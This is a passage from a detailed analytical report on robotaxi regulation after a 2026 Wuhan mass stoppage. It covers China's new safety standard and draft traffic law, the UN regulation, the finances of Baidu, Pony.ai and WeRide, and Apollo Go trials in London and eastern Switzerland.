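The same rule would also make Waymo's conduct in San Francisco hard to defend in China. A short wait for remote confirmation at a dark traffic light might be acceptable as a precaution, but a car that waits several minutes is leaving the problem to remote staff. In China, the system would need a way to cross the junction safely or leave the lane when they don't answer.

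### Whether Wuhan changed the standard

Most of the standard predates the Wuhan outage, though these requirements may look like a response to it. MIIT started the project in 2025. It published a draft on 12 February 2026 and accepted comments until 13 April, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. The outage happened about two weeks before that deadline, so companies and officials still had time to raise it in their comments. MIIT then published a draft for approval on 16 June, which was open for comment from 17 to 24 June, Xinhua reported.

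Several important provisions were already in the February draft. EVmagz reported that the draft used a qualified and attentive driver as its benchmark. It also said that a Level 3 car whose driver ignored a request to take over could move out of the way of traffic and stop, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). The outage didn't lead the drafters to bring forward the proposed start date, which stayed at 1 July 2027.

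Two lists of changes from the 2024 standard have 18 items each and almost the same headings. The Brussels-based Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research (2026) published one on 26 March, five days before the outage, but mistook the draft for a finished standard. The other, in Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026), describes the June draft. Both include additional requirements for Level 4 systems, which the March list places in a separate appendix.

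The lists differ slightly in one item. The March list mentions extra Level 3 requirements for "expressways", and the June list refers to "highways and/or urban expressways". This is probably a difference in translation rather than a reaction to the outage, although Wuhan's ring roads are urban expressways. The item does not apply to Level 4 robotaxis.

The wording under the matching headings may still have changed between the two drafts. The descriptions of lost communication and failed remote assistance come from accounts of the June draft, so the drafters may have added or tightened those clauses after the Wuhan outage. Comparing the Level 4 appendix in the two drafts would show whether they did. On the present evidence, the outage did not create the Level 4 requirements, but it may have made them stricter and almost certainly made them harder for companies to oppose.

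### The UN regulation

China wrote its standard alongside a global one. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum in Geneva adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the first worldwide regulation for automated driving systems. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) lists China, the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan as joint leaders of the work. A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

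The Chinese standard and the UN regulation have much the same structure. The UN regulation also requires manufacturers to manage safety, document their safety case, test the system and maintain safety once the cars are in use, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit*. It includes methods for auditing them. MIIT says its standard covers all the core technical requirements of the UN regulation, which is plausible because the February draft drew on the UN work.

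MIIT describes the Chinese standard as more detailed. It sets separate requirements for Levels 3 and 4, goes further on user information and training, and has a uniform set of test scenarios. Uniform scenarios make it easier to compare manufacturers and harder for a company to choose flattering tests. But because companies know the scenarios in advance, a manufacturer could tune its system to pass them. The safety file helps because it has to cover situations outside the test list.

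The UN regulation may change before long. In November 2026 China joined six other members of the forum, including the EU and the United States, in proposing a second phase of work. Under their timetable, the working group would submit first draft amendments by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The amendments could add requirements for whole fleets, though the published outline of the proposal doesn't mention any. The drafters could easily miss this opportunity if they wait for another mass stoppage before raising the subject.

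### What the draft law would change

The safety standard governs the vehicle as a product, while the Road Traffic Safety Law governs what happens on the road, including fines and accident investigations. The standing committee of China's national legislature gave a full revision of the law its first reading on 25 August 2026 and accepted public comments from 28 August to 26 September. Nine of the draft's 170 articles form a new chapter on automated vehicles.

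The revision was still a draft on 21 November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Chinese bills normally have three readings, so the text could change considerably before it becomes law.

The Ministry of Public Security published an earlier revision proposal in 2021, so the outage did not start the reform, though it may have influenced the new chapter or its timing. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* attributes the current proposal to the outage, but it is an AI-generated summary.

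Before a manufacturer or importer could get approval for an automated vehicle, a qualified laboratory would have to test whether the vehicle obeys traffic rules. The police ministry is preparing a mandatory standard for this test and published a draft on 3 September. Once the vehicle was registered, its owner could use the automated function within its design operating conditions, and the manufacturer would have to prevent it from being switched on outside them. Nobody could modify the function without authorisation.

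This last set of rules could cause a problem if a company includes a network connection in the operating conditions. A cautious lawyer might then advise that the car stop at once when the connection fails, but under the national standard the car should first move somewhere safe. The draft restricts when the function may be activated, not how an active system should finish its trip. It would help if the implementing rules explicitly allowed a minimal risk manoeuvre to continue after the car leaves its operating conditions.

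### Who would be penalised

When a car has no driver, the police have nobody to fine, so Article 97 of the draft makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations while the automated function is active. A company that argues the function had nothing to do with the violation must prove this, as the *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, an unofficial guide to the draft, also notes.

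Placing the burden of proof on the manufacturer makes sense because it has the logs and understands the software. A police officer who finds a robotaxi stopped on a viaduct can't tell whether a server, a map or a sensor caused the stop, and wouldn't need to under Article 97. The manufacturer could escape responsibility in a clear case, for instance if it proved from its records that another vehicle had rammed the robotaxi and broken its steering.

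Starting with the manufacturer works less well when another company runs the service. Hello apparently bought its Zhuzhou cars from Baidu and had its own remote operations centre. If one of Hello's remote operators ordered a car to stop illegally, under the draft the police would start with the manufacturer, which might then have to prove that the order, not the automated function, was to blame. A manufacturer could protect itself by contract, but if the draft also named the company running the service, the police could go to that company directly.

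After an accident, the police could obtain the vehicle's data and the manufacturer would have to cooperate with the investigation. The draft extends compulsory accident insurance to automated vehicles and leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. The public security ministry and other departments would organise risk assessments of automated driving functions. If they found a safety risk, the authorities could order the manufacturer to suspend a system and require a recall or repairs.

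Courts already have some guidance on compensation from an opinion on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. Someone injured in an accident caused by a vehicle defect may claim from the producer or seller under the Civil Code. If the cause is unclear, a court may order manufacturers, operators and others who control the data to hand over complete records. This helps injured people, who could otherwise spend years trying to prove what happened inside a company's software.

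### A Wuhan-type stoppage under both rules

Suppose 100 robotaxis lose their connection and stop on Wuhan's ring roads in autumn 2028. By then the standard will apply to new and existing models. Suppose also that the draft law has passed unchanged and that the cars have full type approval, which a test fleet might not have.

If the cars could still detect their surroundings, steer and brake, the clearest breach would be of the minimal risk requirements. The manufacturer would have to explain why none of the cars tried to reach a safe area. Its safety file would be important evidence. If the file stated that cars leave the lane after losing their link, the outage would have disproved that. If it did not, the inspectors who approved the file would also have to explain why they approved it.

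Relying on remote assistance would be a second possible breach. One passenger's experience in 2026 suggests that a car stayed where it was until an SOS call reached a remote operator, which would mean it depended on outside help to get out of danger. A shutdown caused by a failure of the car's computer would be much easier to defend, so investigators would have to sort the 100 cars by type of fault before deciding how many had broken the rules.

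If a bad software update caused the outage, another mandatory standard would also apply. GB 44496-2024 requires manufacturers to manage updates and has applied to new models seeking approval since July 2026. The on-board data recorders required by GB 44497-2024 should help investigators distinguish an update fault from a lost connection. If a server failed, the recorders might not show why, and investigators would need the server operator's records.

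The stops could also be traffic violations. Under the current law, a driver whose vehicle breaks down must turn on the hazard lights and move it to where it does not obstruct traffic. If the vehicle is hard to move, the driver must also put out a warning sign. If the new law applied the same duty to robotaxis, a stop in traffic by a car that could still drive would be a violation, and the manufacturer would face the penalties under Article 97.

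Those penalties would hardly matter to a large company. Most traffic fines under the current law are at most 200 yuan, so 100 such violations would cost no more than 20,000 yuan. The revision may raise the amounts, but fines designed for individual motorists are unlikely to deter a carmaker.

The power to suspend a system would be far more effective, because officials could stop one manufacturer's cars everywhere until it had fixed the fault, and let its rivals continue. Article 101 would therefore give the government a more precise and more open alternative to a general licence freeze like the one in April 2026, although it would not prohibit another freeze.

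A driver who hit one of the stationary cars could seek compensation, and the police could use the robotaxi's data to work out how long it had been stopped. The robotaxi's manufacturer would probably argue that the driver had been following too closely, and both could be at fault. Passengers who only lost two hours would have a weaker case, because the accident provisions and the Supreme Court's guidance on automated vehicles concern crashes. They would have to rely on their contract with the operator or on general consumer law.

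### Faults that stop many cars

Neither MIIT's account of the standard nor the published summaries of the draft law mention a limit on how many cars one fault may stop, or a requirement to divide a fleet among separate servers or send updates to a few cars first. A company could in theory make every car compliant and still connect its entire national fleet to one platform. If that platform failed, better minimal risk manoeuvres would leave the cars in safer places, but thousands of people would still need other transport.

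Such a limit probably belongs in the operator's permit rather than in a vehicle standard, because MIIT approves a model before anyone knows how many cars an operator will buy, where it will send them or which servers they will share. A city could require the operator to show that no single server failure would stop more than, for example, 50 cars, and to test this before adding cars to its fleet. The number should depend on how many cars rescue crews can reach quickly.

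Shanghai's final test rules show how a city can achieve something similar without setting a limit. Article 15, in effect since 30 October 2026, requires a company to send staff to a driverless test car within 15 minutes if it cannot move, down from two hours in the earlier draft. One standby crew is enough for a single breakdown, but if 100 cars broke down together and each needed its own crew, the company would need 100 crews on standby. Few companies would pay for that, so the rule gives them a strong reason to prevent large stoppages or design cars that can clear the road by themselves.

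The rule could work badly if officials judge companies only by how quickly staff set out. A company might send one employee towards ten cars and record all ten as dealt with. Shanghai would get better information by also recording when someone reached each car and when the passenger got out. According to published accounts, the national rules set no comparable time limits and no minimum number of people to answer emergency calls.

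### Reports the public can read

The draft law would give investigators much better access to data, and the manufacturer would have to cooperate with the police after a crash. But neither the draft law nor the standard appears to require investigators to publish their findings. After another outage, Wuhan's authorities could again withhold the cause, leaving the public with no explanation beyond "system failure".

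MIIT is preparing a separate mandatory standard for reporting safety events. It would connect vehicles and company platforms to a national supervision platform, which could let officials notice when many cars stop at almost the same moment. The project formally began on 30 September 2026 with an 18-month schedule, so it should finish around the end of March 2028, nine months after the main safety standard takes effect. Its outline covers communication between companies and the government but does not mention public access.

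Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold server layouts, which can help attackers, and trip records, which can identify passengers. A useful public report could leave these out, but it would need to give the number of cars, when each one stopped and restarted, the type of road, any collisions or injuries, the cause, and what the company had changed. Another city could then ask its own operator whether it had the same weakness before letting it add cars.

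## Effects on Baidu, Pony AI, WeRide and their rivals

Baidu lost its largest robotaxi service for four months and had regained only part of it by late November. Pony.ai and WeRide, its two main Chinese rivals, kept operating and had expanded their fleets by the autumn. All three were also growing in markets outside mainland China, which the freeze did not cover.

### Share prices

The best-documented market reaction came on 29 April, when Bloomberg reported the freeze. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% in Hong Kong that day, and Pony.ai's and WeRide's each fell by around 2%. By then, Pony.ai's shares were down about 30% for the year and WeRide's almost 10%, so most of those losses came before the report.

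The 3.9% drop was measured at the day's low, not at the close, and Bloomberg did not compare it with the wider market. If Hong Kong shares in general fell by 1%, the news about Baidu would explain at most 2.9 percentage points of the drop.

A one-day share price move reflects how much the news differed from what investors already expected. They had known about the outage for four weeks, and some had probably guessed that regulators would react. The move also depends on how much of a company's value comes from robotaxis. If robotaxis made up a tenth of Baidu's value and the freeze caused all of the 3.9% fall, investors would have cut their valuation of the robotaxi business by 39%. That seems too much for a delay of unknown length, so other news or the general market probably played a part. Pony.ai's whole business is automated driving, so its 2% fall looks more consistent with investors expecting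 a short interruption.

Quarterly results moved the shares about as much. Baidu's American shares rose more than 3% before the market opened on 18 May, during the freeze. Stocktwits' *BIDU Flexes AI Business Strength In Q1* credited growth in the AI business. The shares fell more than 4% before the market opened on 18 August, after Baidu missed revenue forecasts by less than 1%, according to 东方财富网's *百度二季度营收同比降4%至313亿元 一般性业务收入中AI占比连续两季过半* (2026).

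Robotaxi shares still fell after permits returned in July. WeRide's American shares lost 7.09%, 11.04% and 8.58% on three consecutive days in November, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). The combined fall was 24%, in a week when the company reported record revenue.

### What Baidu reported

Baidu's first quarter ended on 31 March, about three hours after the cars began to stop, so the outage hardly affected its figures. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million driverless rides and a peak of more than 350,000 in one week of March. The quarterly total was slightly below the previous quarter's 3.4 million. Annual growth in Apollo Go's total rides had already slowed before the outage, from over 200% in the fourth quarter (AlphaSense, *Baidu Inc Earnings*) to over 120% in the first.

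By the time Baidu published these results on 18 May, Wuhan, its largest robotaxi city, had been without the service for almost seven weeks. The operational highlights mention neither the outage nor the suspension, and describe Apollo Go's safety record as "outstanding". Robin Li told analysts that the service had had "a strong quarter", according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2026), which was true of the period the results covered.

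Baidu's later figures make it harder to track the number of rides. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives a cumulative total of over 23 million rides but no count for the second quarter. The third-quarter figures in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) include no ride total. Baidu instead gave distance, about 34 million kilometres in the quarter.

A rough estimate from Baidu's cumulative totals suggests that Apollo Go's ridership almost certainly fell, probably by half or more. Baidu had reported over 22 million rides as of April. If it rounded both that total and the later one down to the nearest million, Apollo Go provided fewer than two million rides between the two dates. At its first-quarter pace, it would have provided about 2.1 million in May and June alone, and about 3.7 million by the time of the August results.

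Much of this is due to Wuhan. If its 500 to 1,000 cars each made 20 trips a day, the peak figure FintecDaily gave, they provided 70,000 to 140,000 rides a week, or 20% to 40% of Apollo Go's best week. The temporary suspensions in other cities would account for some of the rest.

Distance is an unreliable way to estimate rides because it includes test drives and trips without a passenger. By the spring of 2026 Apollo Go's cars had driven about 330 million kilometres and provided 22 million rides, or 15 kilometres per ride. At that ratio, 34 million kilometres in the third quarter would mean about 2.3 million rides, well below the first quarter. But much of the early distance was testing, so the current ratio may be lower. At 10 kilometres per ride, the estimate would be 3.4 million, slightly more than in the first quarter. The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether Apollo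 Go had recovered by September.

Apollo Go's city count rose from 26 in February to 27 in May, 28 in August and 30 in October. The count includes test sites, so it could keep rising while Baidu's largest service was shut.

Baidu also reported that driverless orders in Shenzhen grew by about 170% between the second and third quarters. This overstates the growth in daily rides, because the Shenzhen service was suspended for part of the second quarter. If it ran for one month of that quarter and all three months of the next, orders would have grown by 200% with no increase in daily rides.

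### Pony.ai and WeRide

Pony.ai had just over 1,700 robotaxis in late May. Pony AI (2026) reported 1,975 in its second-quarter results, and its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reported 2,768 on 30 September. About three quarters of the growth since May came after the second-quarter count. The smaller increase before that count is compatible with a freeze, because a company can count cars it has built but not yet licensed, or cars it has sent abroad.

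The company kept the target of 3,500 cars that it had set in May. It needed 732 more in the last three months of the year, or 244 a month, a pace it had at least matched since the previous count. It also aimed to operate in 20 cities worldwide and to earn 3.5 times as much from robotaxis as in 2025.

The filing also helps explain how Pony.ai could expand into central Guangzhou during the freeze. The service there relies on a demonstration operation licence from April, which Pony.ai may have received just before the freeze began.

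Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue rose to 119 million yuan in the third quarter, up 165.4% from a year earlier and 47.1% from the second quarter, according to 杨's *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (2026). Revenue from passenger fares grew by almost 400%. But part of the robotaxi revenue comes from delivering cars to partners, and it can stop if they don't order more. 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) calculates that product sales grew almost twice as fast as services in the first nine months, mainly because of these deliveries.

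WeRide had more than 1,800 robotaxis at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网, and more than 2,300 at the end of October, according to WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). About 200 of the roughly 500 added cars were in the Middle East, where the fleet grew from around 400 to 600.

WeRide depends far less on revenue from Chinese passengers than one would expect from the size of its fleet. Its robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan in the third quarter, but more than 90% came from abroad, leaving roughly 10 million yuan from China. The company says its Chinese robotaxis average 21 rides a day. At 10 yuan a ride, a car would take 21 × 10 × 92 = 19,320 yuan over the 92-day quarter, so 10 million yuan corresponds to about 520 cars. WeRide had around 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East, most of them presumably in China. Either many of these were not carrying paying passengers,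 or fares were very low, or partners kept much of the money. In each case, a three-month halt in Chinese permits would have cost WeRide little immediate revenue.

### Why a frozen fleet is expensive

Robotaxi companies use "unit economics" to describe whether one car's fares cover that car's own costs, such as charging, cleaning, insurance and wear. Pony.ai's cars began to cover their own costs in Guangzhou and then in Shenzhen, and WeRide's did so in Guangzhou in the third quarter. Both companies still lose money because the surplus from their cars doesn't cover research, headquarters and launches in new cities. Those costs barely change when a company adds a car. Pony.ai's operating expenses grew by 3.1% in a year when its revenue grew by 75.2%.

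Pony.ai would need roughly 16,600 robotaxis, six times its fleet, for fares to cover its operating expenses, even if the cars cost nothing to run. Those expenses were $76.6 million, or about 514 million yuan, in the third quarter. The estimate assumes that each car completes 21 rides a day at 16 yuan, the top of Apollo Go's Wuhan range of 4 to 16 yuan, which brings in 336 yuan a day, or about 31,000 yuan a quarter. If a third of each fare were left after running costs, a share chosen only for illustration, Pony.ai would need about 50,000 cars.

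Pony.ai's actual fares may be higher than Wuhan's, and its expenses also cover its lorry business. Both would reduce the number, but hardly to anywhere near 2,768.

The fares a company loses during a freeze are small compared with its operating losses. If 750 planned cars each started work three months (92 days) late, and each would have earned 336 yuan a day, the company would lose about 23 million yuan in fares, less than 5% of Pony.ai's operating expenses for one quarter. But if the delay also pushed back its break-even date by three months, the company would have to finance another quarter of losses. Pony.ai's operating loss in the third quarter, excluding share-based pay, was 391 million yuan.

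The lasting harm to a company depends on whether it can catch up after the freeze. Pony.ai apparently did, since it stayed on course for a target it had set during the freeze. A year-long freeze would have done more harm, because manufacturers, partners and investors would have changed their plans.

WeRide's accounts show why a long freeze would worry investors. In the third quarter, its research spending was 1.45 times its revenue, and its loss before share-based pay widened by 22.1% to 337 million yuan. Cash and similar holdings fell by about 2.47 billion yuan in nine months, to 4.66 billion. At that rate they would last another 17 months, but the chief financial officer, Jennifer Li, says the company has enough for more than four years. The two figures can both be right if some of the decline came from one-off payments or if revenue keeps rising quickly. Operating cash flow would help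 show whether they are, but 凤凰网 notes that the company did not disclose it.

### What the idle cars in Wuhan cost

Baidu's cars in Wuhan earned nothing for the 122 days from 1 April to the end of July. At 20 rides a day and 10 yuan a ride, each car would have taken 200 yuan a day, so the lost fares come to 12.2 million yuan for 500 cars or 24.4 million for 1,000. The true loss was probably lower, because 20 rides a day is a peak figure.

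Baidu saved the cost of charging and cleaning the parked cars, but they continued to lose value. If a car costs, say, 200,000 yuan and lasts five years, it loses about 110 yuan of value a day whether or not it is driven. Baidu would have borne this cost anyway, so it does not add to the loss from missed fares. On these assumptions, more than half of those fares would have gone towards covering it.

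Even 24.4 million yuan is less than 0.1% of Baidu's second-quarter revenue of 31.3 billion yuan. The suspension mattered more because Apollo Go had started making a profit per car in Wuhan, according to FintecDaily, and Baidu had used the city to show that a large driverless service could work.

Parked cars also gather no driving data, though simulation is making this less of a handicap. On 3 November Baidu launched Apollo World, a system that can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go's real cars drove about 370,000 kilometres a day in the third quarter. But simulated driving would have revealed the Wuhan fault only if the simulation had included the servers as well as the roads.

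### New managers and a new goal at Apollo Go

Chen Jingkai (陈竞凯), the chief scientist of Baidu's automated-driving group, who helped build Apollo Go, announced his departure during the suspension. Li Yuxin (黎宇昕), a younger manager known for bringing products to market quickly, moved from another post to run Apollo Go's products. 数智研究社 reported both changes on 9 July and wrote that management had stopped pursuing test distance and licences and now wanted a positive gross margin, meaning revenue above the direct cost of providing the rides.

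The article does not show that the outage caused these changes. A chief scientist may leave for many reasons, and Baidu has not publicly blamed anyone. Competition could also explain the new goal, since Pony.ai and WeRide were telling investors about profitable cars.

However, it suggests that Apollo Go as a whole was not covering its direct costs, whatever individual cars earned in Wuhan. Stopping service in the city made the goal harder to reach, because Baidu lost the fares but still had some of the costs. The pursuit of better margins also gives Baidu a reason to spend less on remote operators and roadside crews, who were already too few on 31 March. Baidu does not publish the number of cars per remote operator, which would show whether the new managers avoided such cuts.

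### Who gained

Wuhan's taxi and ride-hailing drivers probably benefited first. With 500 to 1,000 robotaxis off the road, as many as 10,000 to 20,000 trips a day had to be made some other way, usually at a higher fare.

Companies that received permits from July onwards, such as Momenta and Xpeng, gained less than the timing suggests, because the freeze may only have delayed permits they would have received anyway. They still caught up somewhat with Baidu, which spent those months repairing its position in cities where it already operated.

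Pony.ai is more likely to have benefited. Besides enlarging its fleet, it connected its two separate service areas in Guangzhou, added newly licensed driverless cars to its service in Shanghai's Pudong district and began deployment in Hangzhou, Chongqing and the Hengqin area of Zhuhai. Insurers cut the premium for its newest cars by 19% at renewal, to about 40% of what a taxi with a human driver costs to insure, so they evidently did not raise premiums for every robotaxi company because of the Wuhan outage. But insurers mostly pay for crashes, so premiums reveal little about the risk of a mass stoppage.

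虎嗅网 doubts that Pony.ai's lead is secure, because its rivals can also get permits, passengers, factories and outside capital. The freeze, which lasted about three months, did not change their access to these.

### Growth in the Gulf and Asia

Apollo Go and WeRide both expanded in the United Arab Emirates. Baidu launched its own booking app in Dubai in March and by May was running driverless cars in several parts of the city. It doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter but did not give the number of cars. WeRide operates in Dubai and Abu Dhabi and plans to cover all of both city centres by the end of the year.

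Each company claims to lead by a measure that favours it. A sponsored article on Caixin's website calls Apollo Go's driverless fleet the largest in Dubai, while WeRide says it is Uber's largest automated-driving partner outside the United States. Both claims may be true, since the first is about fleets in one city and the second is about partners of one ride-hailing platform.

Hong Kong, which licenses cars separately from the mainland, gave Baidu its first permit for tests with nobody in the car, and Baidu began them on the airport island. Traffic there keeps to the left, so the software has to learn to drive on the opposite side of the road from the mainland. WeRide carries passengers in Singapore. In Kazakhstan, Baidu and Pony.ai have committed only to exploring a service. Baidu signed a memorandum with Turlov Private Holding, and Pony.ai signed one with the ride-hailing company inDrive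 and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Abroad, the Chinese companies usually rely on partners to buy the cars. WeRide supplies the technology and remote support, and a local partner pays for the fleet and runs it. Pony.ai sells cars to partners and then collects a licence fee while they are in use. In its filing, it reports plans for more than 4,000 such cars, but these are still at the agreement or negotiation stage. This approach needs less capital and shifts some of the risk to the partner, which would own the idle cars if a foreign regulator suspended the fleet for four months.

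### Whether the freeze pushed companies abroad

The main foreign projects were already under way before the freeze. Baidu's Dubai app appeared before the outage. Pony.ai's first European service, in Zagreb, opened on 8 April, six days before the ministries ordered their safety review, and must have taken months to prepare. Several foreign announcements, including both Kazakh memoranda, came after the freeze, when companies with finished cars but no Chinese permits for them had a reason to look abroad.

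WeRide already earned nearly a third of its revenue abroad in the third quarter of 2025, before either the Zhuzhou accident or the Wuhan outage. Its foreign revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 146.9 million yuan, 171.5% higher than a year earlier. The 2025 figure was therefore about 54 million yuan, out of total revenue of about 171 million.

A shortage of permits at home also doesn't easily explain overseas growth after July. Chinese cities were issuing licences again when WeRide added its 200 Middle Eastern cars between the end of July and the end of October. The companies give commercial reasons for expanding abroad. WeRide reports higher margins there, and Pony.ai says it is concentrating on markets where fares are high.

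The freeze may have sped up some of these plans. The claim is more persuasive if it includes the pause of late 2024, because a company that has seen permits stop twice in two years has good reason to want income from abroad that Chinese regulators cannot interrupt. It would be evidence for this if a company had decided, soon after either pause, to redirect cars abroad that it had meant for a Chinese city, but none of the three has disclosed such a decision.

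## Robotaxi plans in Europe and Poland after Wuhan

Baidu and WeRide plan to carry European passengers in driverless cars in 2027. Apollo Go is testing in London and eastern Switzerland, and WeRide has announced a service in Denmark. All three projects moved forward after the Wuhan outage. No European regulator, city or partner is known to have changed its plans or conditions because of it.

### Apollo Go in London

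The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft announced in December 2025 that they would try Baidu's cars in London the following year. On 28 July 2026, FREENOW, a European taxi app owned by Lyft, began tests with Apollo Go in Brent, a London borough with urban and suburban roads. The test cars are RT6s, Apollo Go's sixth-generation model, and carry safety operators. Uber said that Apollo Go cars were now driving on London's public roads, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

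FREENOW and Baidu plan to offer public rides in 2027 if regulators approve. *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 24 October that no launch date had been confirmed. The companies had demonstrated a car in London two days earlier and wanted to remove the onboard staff during 2027. *Baidu teste ses robotaxis à Londres avant 2027* (Tessier, 2026) also gives 2027 as the target for a driverless commercial launch.

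Lyft will run the booking platform and daily operations, while Baidu supplies the cars and technical support. If Baidu's servers failed, Lyft might still know which passengers were in which cars, and FREENOW could send ordinary taxis to collect them. But without Baidu, Lyft's staff might not be able to see why a car had stopped or move it. The two companies would need to agree in advance who answers the passenger, who calls the police and who sends a crew.

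### What British rules require

A company can test an automated car on British roads without a special permit if the car is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator is ready to take control. The operator may be outside the car, but under the government's code of practice, the test should be as safe as it would be with a driver inside.

Paid driverless rides need further approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can issue permits for automated passenger services in England. If a service resembles a taxi or minicab, the local licensing authority must also consent, which in London means Transport for London. San Francisco had no comparable power to withhold consent from Waymo. The government must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services likely to be affected, so London's fire and ambulance services should be able to ask about blocked roads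 and unanswered hotlines before a launch.

The Act does not set a maximum number of cars per remote operator or a time limit for reaching a stranded passenger. Officials could include both limits in a permit, along with a test of what the cars do when they lose their data link. Under the Act's full licensing scheme, which the government planned to introduce in the second half of 2027, a company running driverless cars would be responsible for detecting and handling problems during a trip. The scheme's safety benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, similar to the benchmark in China's new standard. Stopping in a fast lane because of a lost data link would be hard to reconcile with either.

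### Apollo Go in eastern Switzerland

PostBus, Swiss Post's bus company, is preparing an on-demand service called AmiGo in the cantons of St. Gallen, Appenzell Innerrhoden and Appenzell Ausserrhoden. It is meant to supplement public transport in a largely rural area of about 80 square kilometres. Baidu provides the cars and the technology, and PostBus runs the control centre.

The Swiss Federal Roads Office (ASTRA in German, FEDRO in English) approved the trial. Its list of pilot projects, *Übersicht über abgeschlossene Pilotversuche Intelligente Mobilität in der Schweiz* (2026), gives a start date of 28 May 2026, about eight weeks after the Wuhan outage, and an end date of 30 June 2029. The trial begins with five RT6 cars and may grow to 25. The cars may use 610 kilometres of road in 16 municipalities, at up to 80 kilometres an hour in automated mode.

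Before getting the permit, the cars had to pass ASTRA's basic test at a driving centre in Hinwil, according to PostBus' *AmiGo project update summer 2026* (2026). Drivers had been mapping the roads since December 2025. Automated tests began on 1 June with a safety driver in every car and no customers, according to PostBus' *AmiGo granted FEDRO permit and begins hands-free testing with safety drivers*. PostBus plans to admit a closed group of test users, then run the first trips without safety drivers, and start regular service in 2027.

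ASTRA divides the trial into four phases:

- In phase 1, a safety driver stays behind the wheel. By the end, PostBus must prove that the cars can drive safely without human help.
- In phase 2, the safety driver leaves, and one remote assistant watches each car throughout. Passengers may now ride.
- In phase 3, two assistants look after four cars, again only after further proof of safety.
- In phase 4, a group of assistants looks after a larger group of cars. ASTRA's list does not specify the ratio.

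PostBus describes a permit for operation with safety drivers, but press reports made it sound broader. La Télé's *CarPostal autorisée à lancer des taxis autonomes en Suisse orientale* (2026) reported that the cars would be able to run without drivers. Both descriptions have a basis in ASTRA's list, because the approved trial includes driverless phases that PostBus has to qualify for one at a time.

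The cars still had safety drivers in November. On 10 November, a reversing vehicle touched a moving AmiGo car, according to The Machine Record's *A reversing vehicle touched an AmiGo test vehicle*. Someone was injured and the police came. A safety driver was steering the AmiGo car manually, so the collision is not evidence about Baidu's software. The public can learn about incidents in the Swiss trials through the freedom of information law, under which ASTRA released its list of them on 30 November.

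### How AmiGo could cope with stopped cars

If an AmiGo car gets stuck, a remote driver may move it off the road by the shortest route to a safe stopping place, in steps of 50 centimetres and at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. Moving a car 30 metres would take 60 steps, or three minutes at three seconds a step, which is much faster than a crew could usually reach it. Short steps also limit the damage if the link fails while the car is moving.

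The method still requires a working link to that car. If 25 cars lost their connection together, PostBus would have to send people to them. If it had, say, three crews and each needed half an hour per car, five cars would take an hour and 25 would take four and a half hours. PostBus therefore needs a new rescue plan, as well as more remote assistants, to expand from five cars to 25.

A mass stoppage would be less disruptive on rural roads, since few vehicles would be stuck behind each car, but each stopped car could still be dangerous. A driver at 80 kilometres an hour needs about 70 metres to react and brake on a dry road, and may not see a car stopped beyond a bend until it is closer than that.

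PostBus says the cars process their sensor data on board in real time, but they might still be programmed to stop when the connection drops. PostBus also cites Apollo Go's long experience, which includes Wuhan, but its permit announcement does not mention the outage there. It would be more useful to know how several moving AmiGo cars respond when engineers cut their connections at the same time.

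### What the Swiss authorities check

The Bundesrat's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), a government ordinance, sets the national rules for automated driving. According to Bulletin's *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (2026), it took effect on 1 March 2025 and allows driverless Level 4 vehicles on defined routes. ASTRA explains in its notes on the ordinance that an authority must approve the route in advance and a human operator must supervise the vehicles.

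The canton where the vehicles are registered decides whether to approve regular services outside the trial scheme. It must consult the municipalities, and approval also requires consent from any other canton on the route and, if the route includes national roads, from ASTRA. Cantons do not have to consider applications until March 2028. AmiGo's trial permit runs well beyond that date, so PostBus could probably start its 2027 service under that permit.

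ASTRA's guidance for the cantons, *Weisungen über die Genehmigung von Einsatzbereichen für führerlose Fahrzeuge* (2025), is not legally binding. It recommends three steps. Officials first check the company's documents, including its plan for remote operators and their communication links. They then divide the route into junctions and stretches of road and rate how difficult each one is. Finally, without testing the vehicle themselves, they decide whether it can handle them, relying mainly on the manufacturer's confirmation and the vehicle's type approval.

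This procedure should find a roundabout that the cars cannot manage. It could easily miss a server fault, which is not tied to any stretch of road and could affect all the cars at once. The first step is the most likely to catch one, but only if officials ask how many cars depend on the same server and what happens to their passengers when it fails. The guidance allows a canton to go beyond the minimum checks.

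Remote driving has technical limits. According to SAAM, the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility, ASTRA has published a study of how much network delay a remote driver can manage, how to filter out false alarms and what skills operators need. These issues matter most when the connection is slow, because a car that loses its connection completely has to operate without a remote driver.

### WeRide in Denmark and Switzerland

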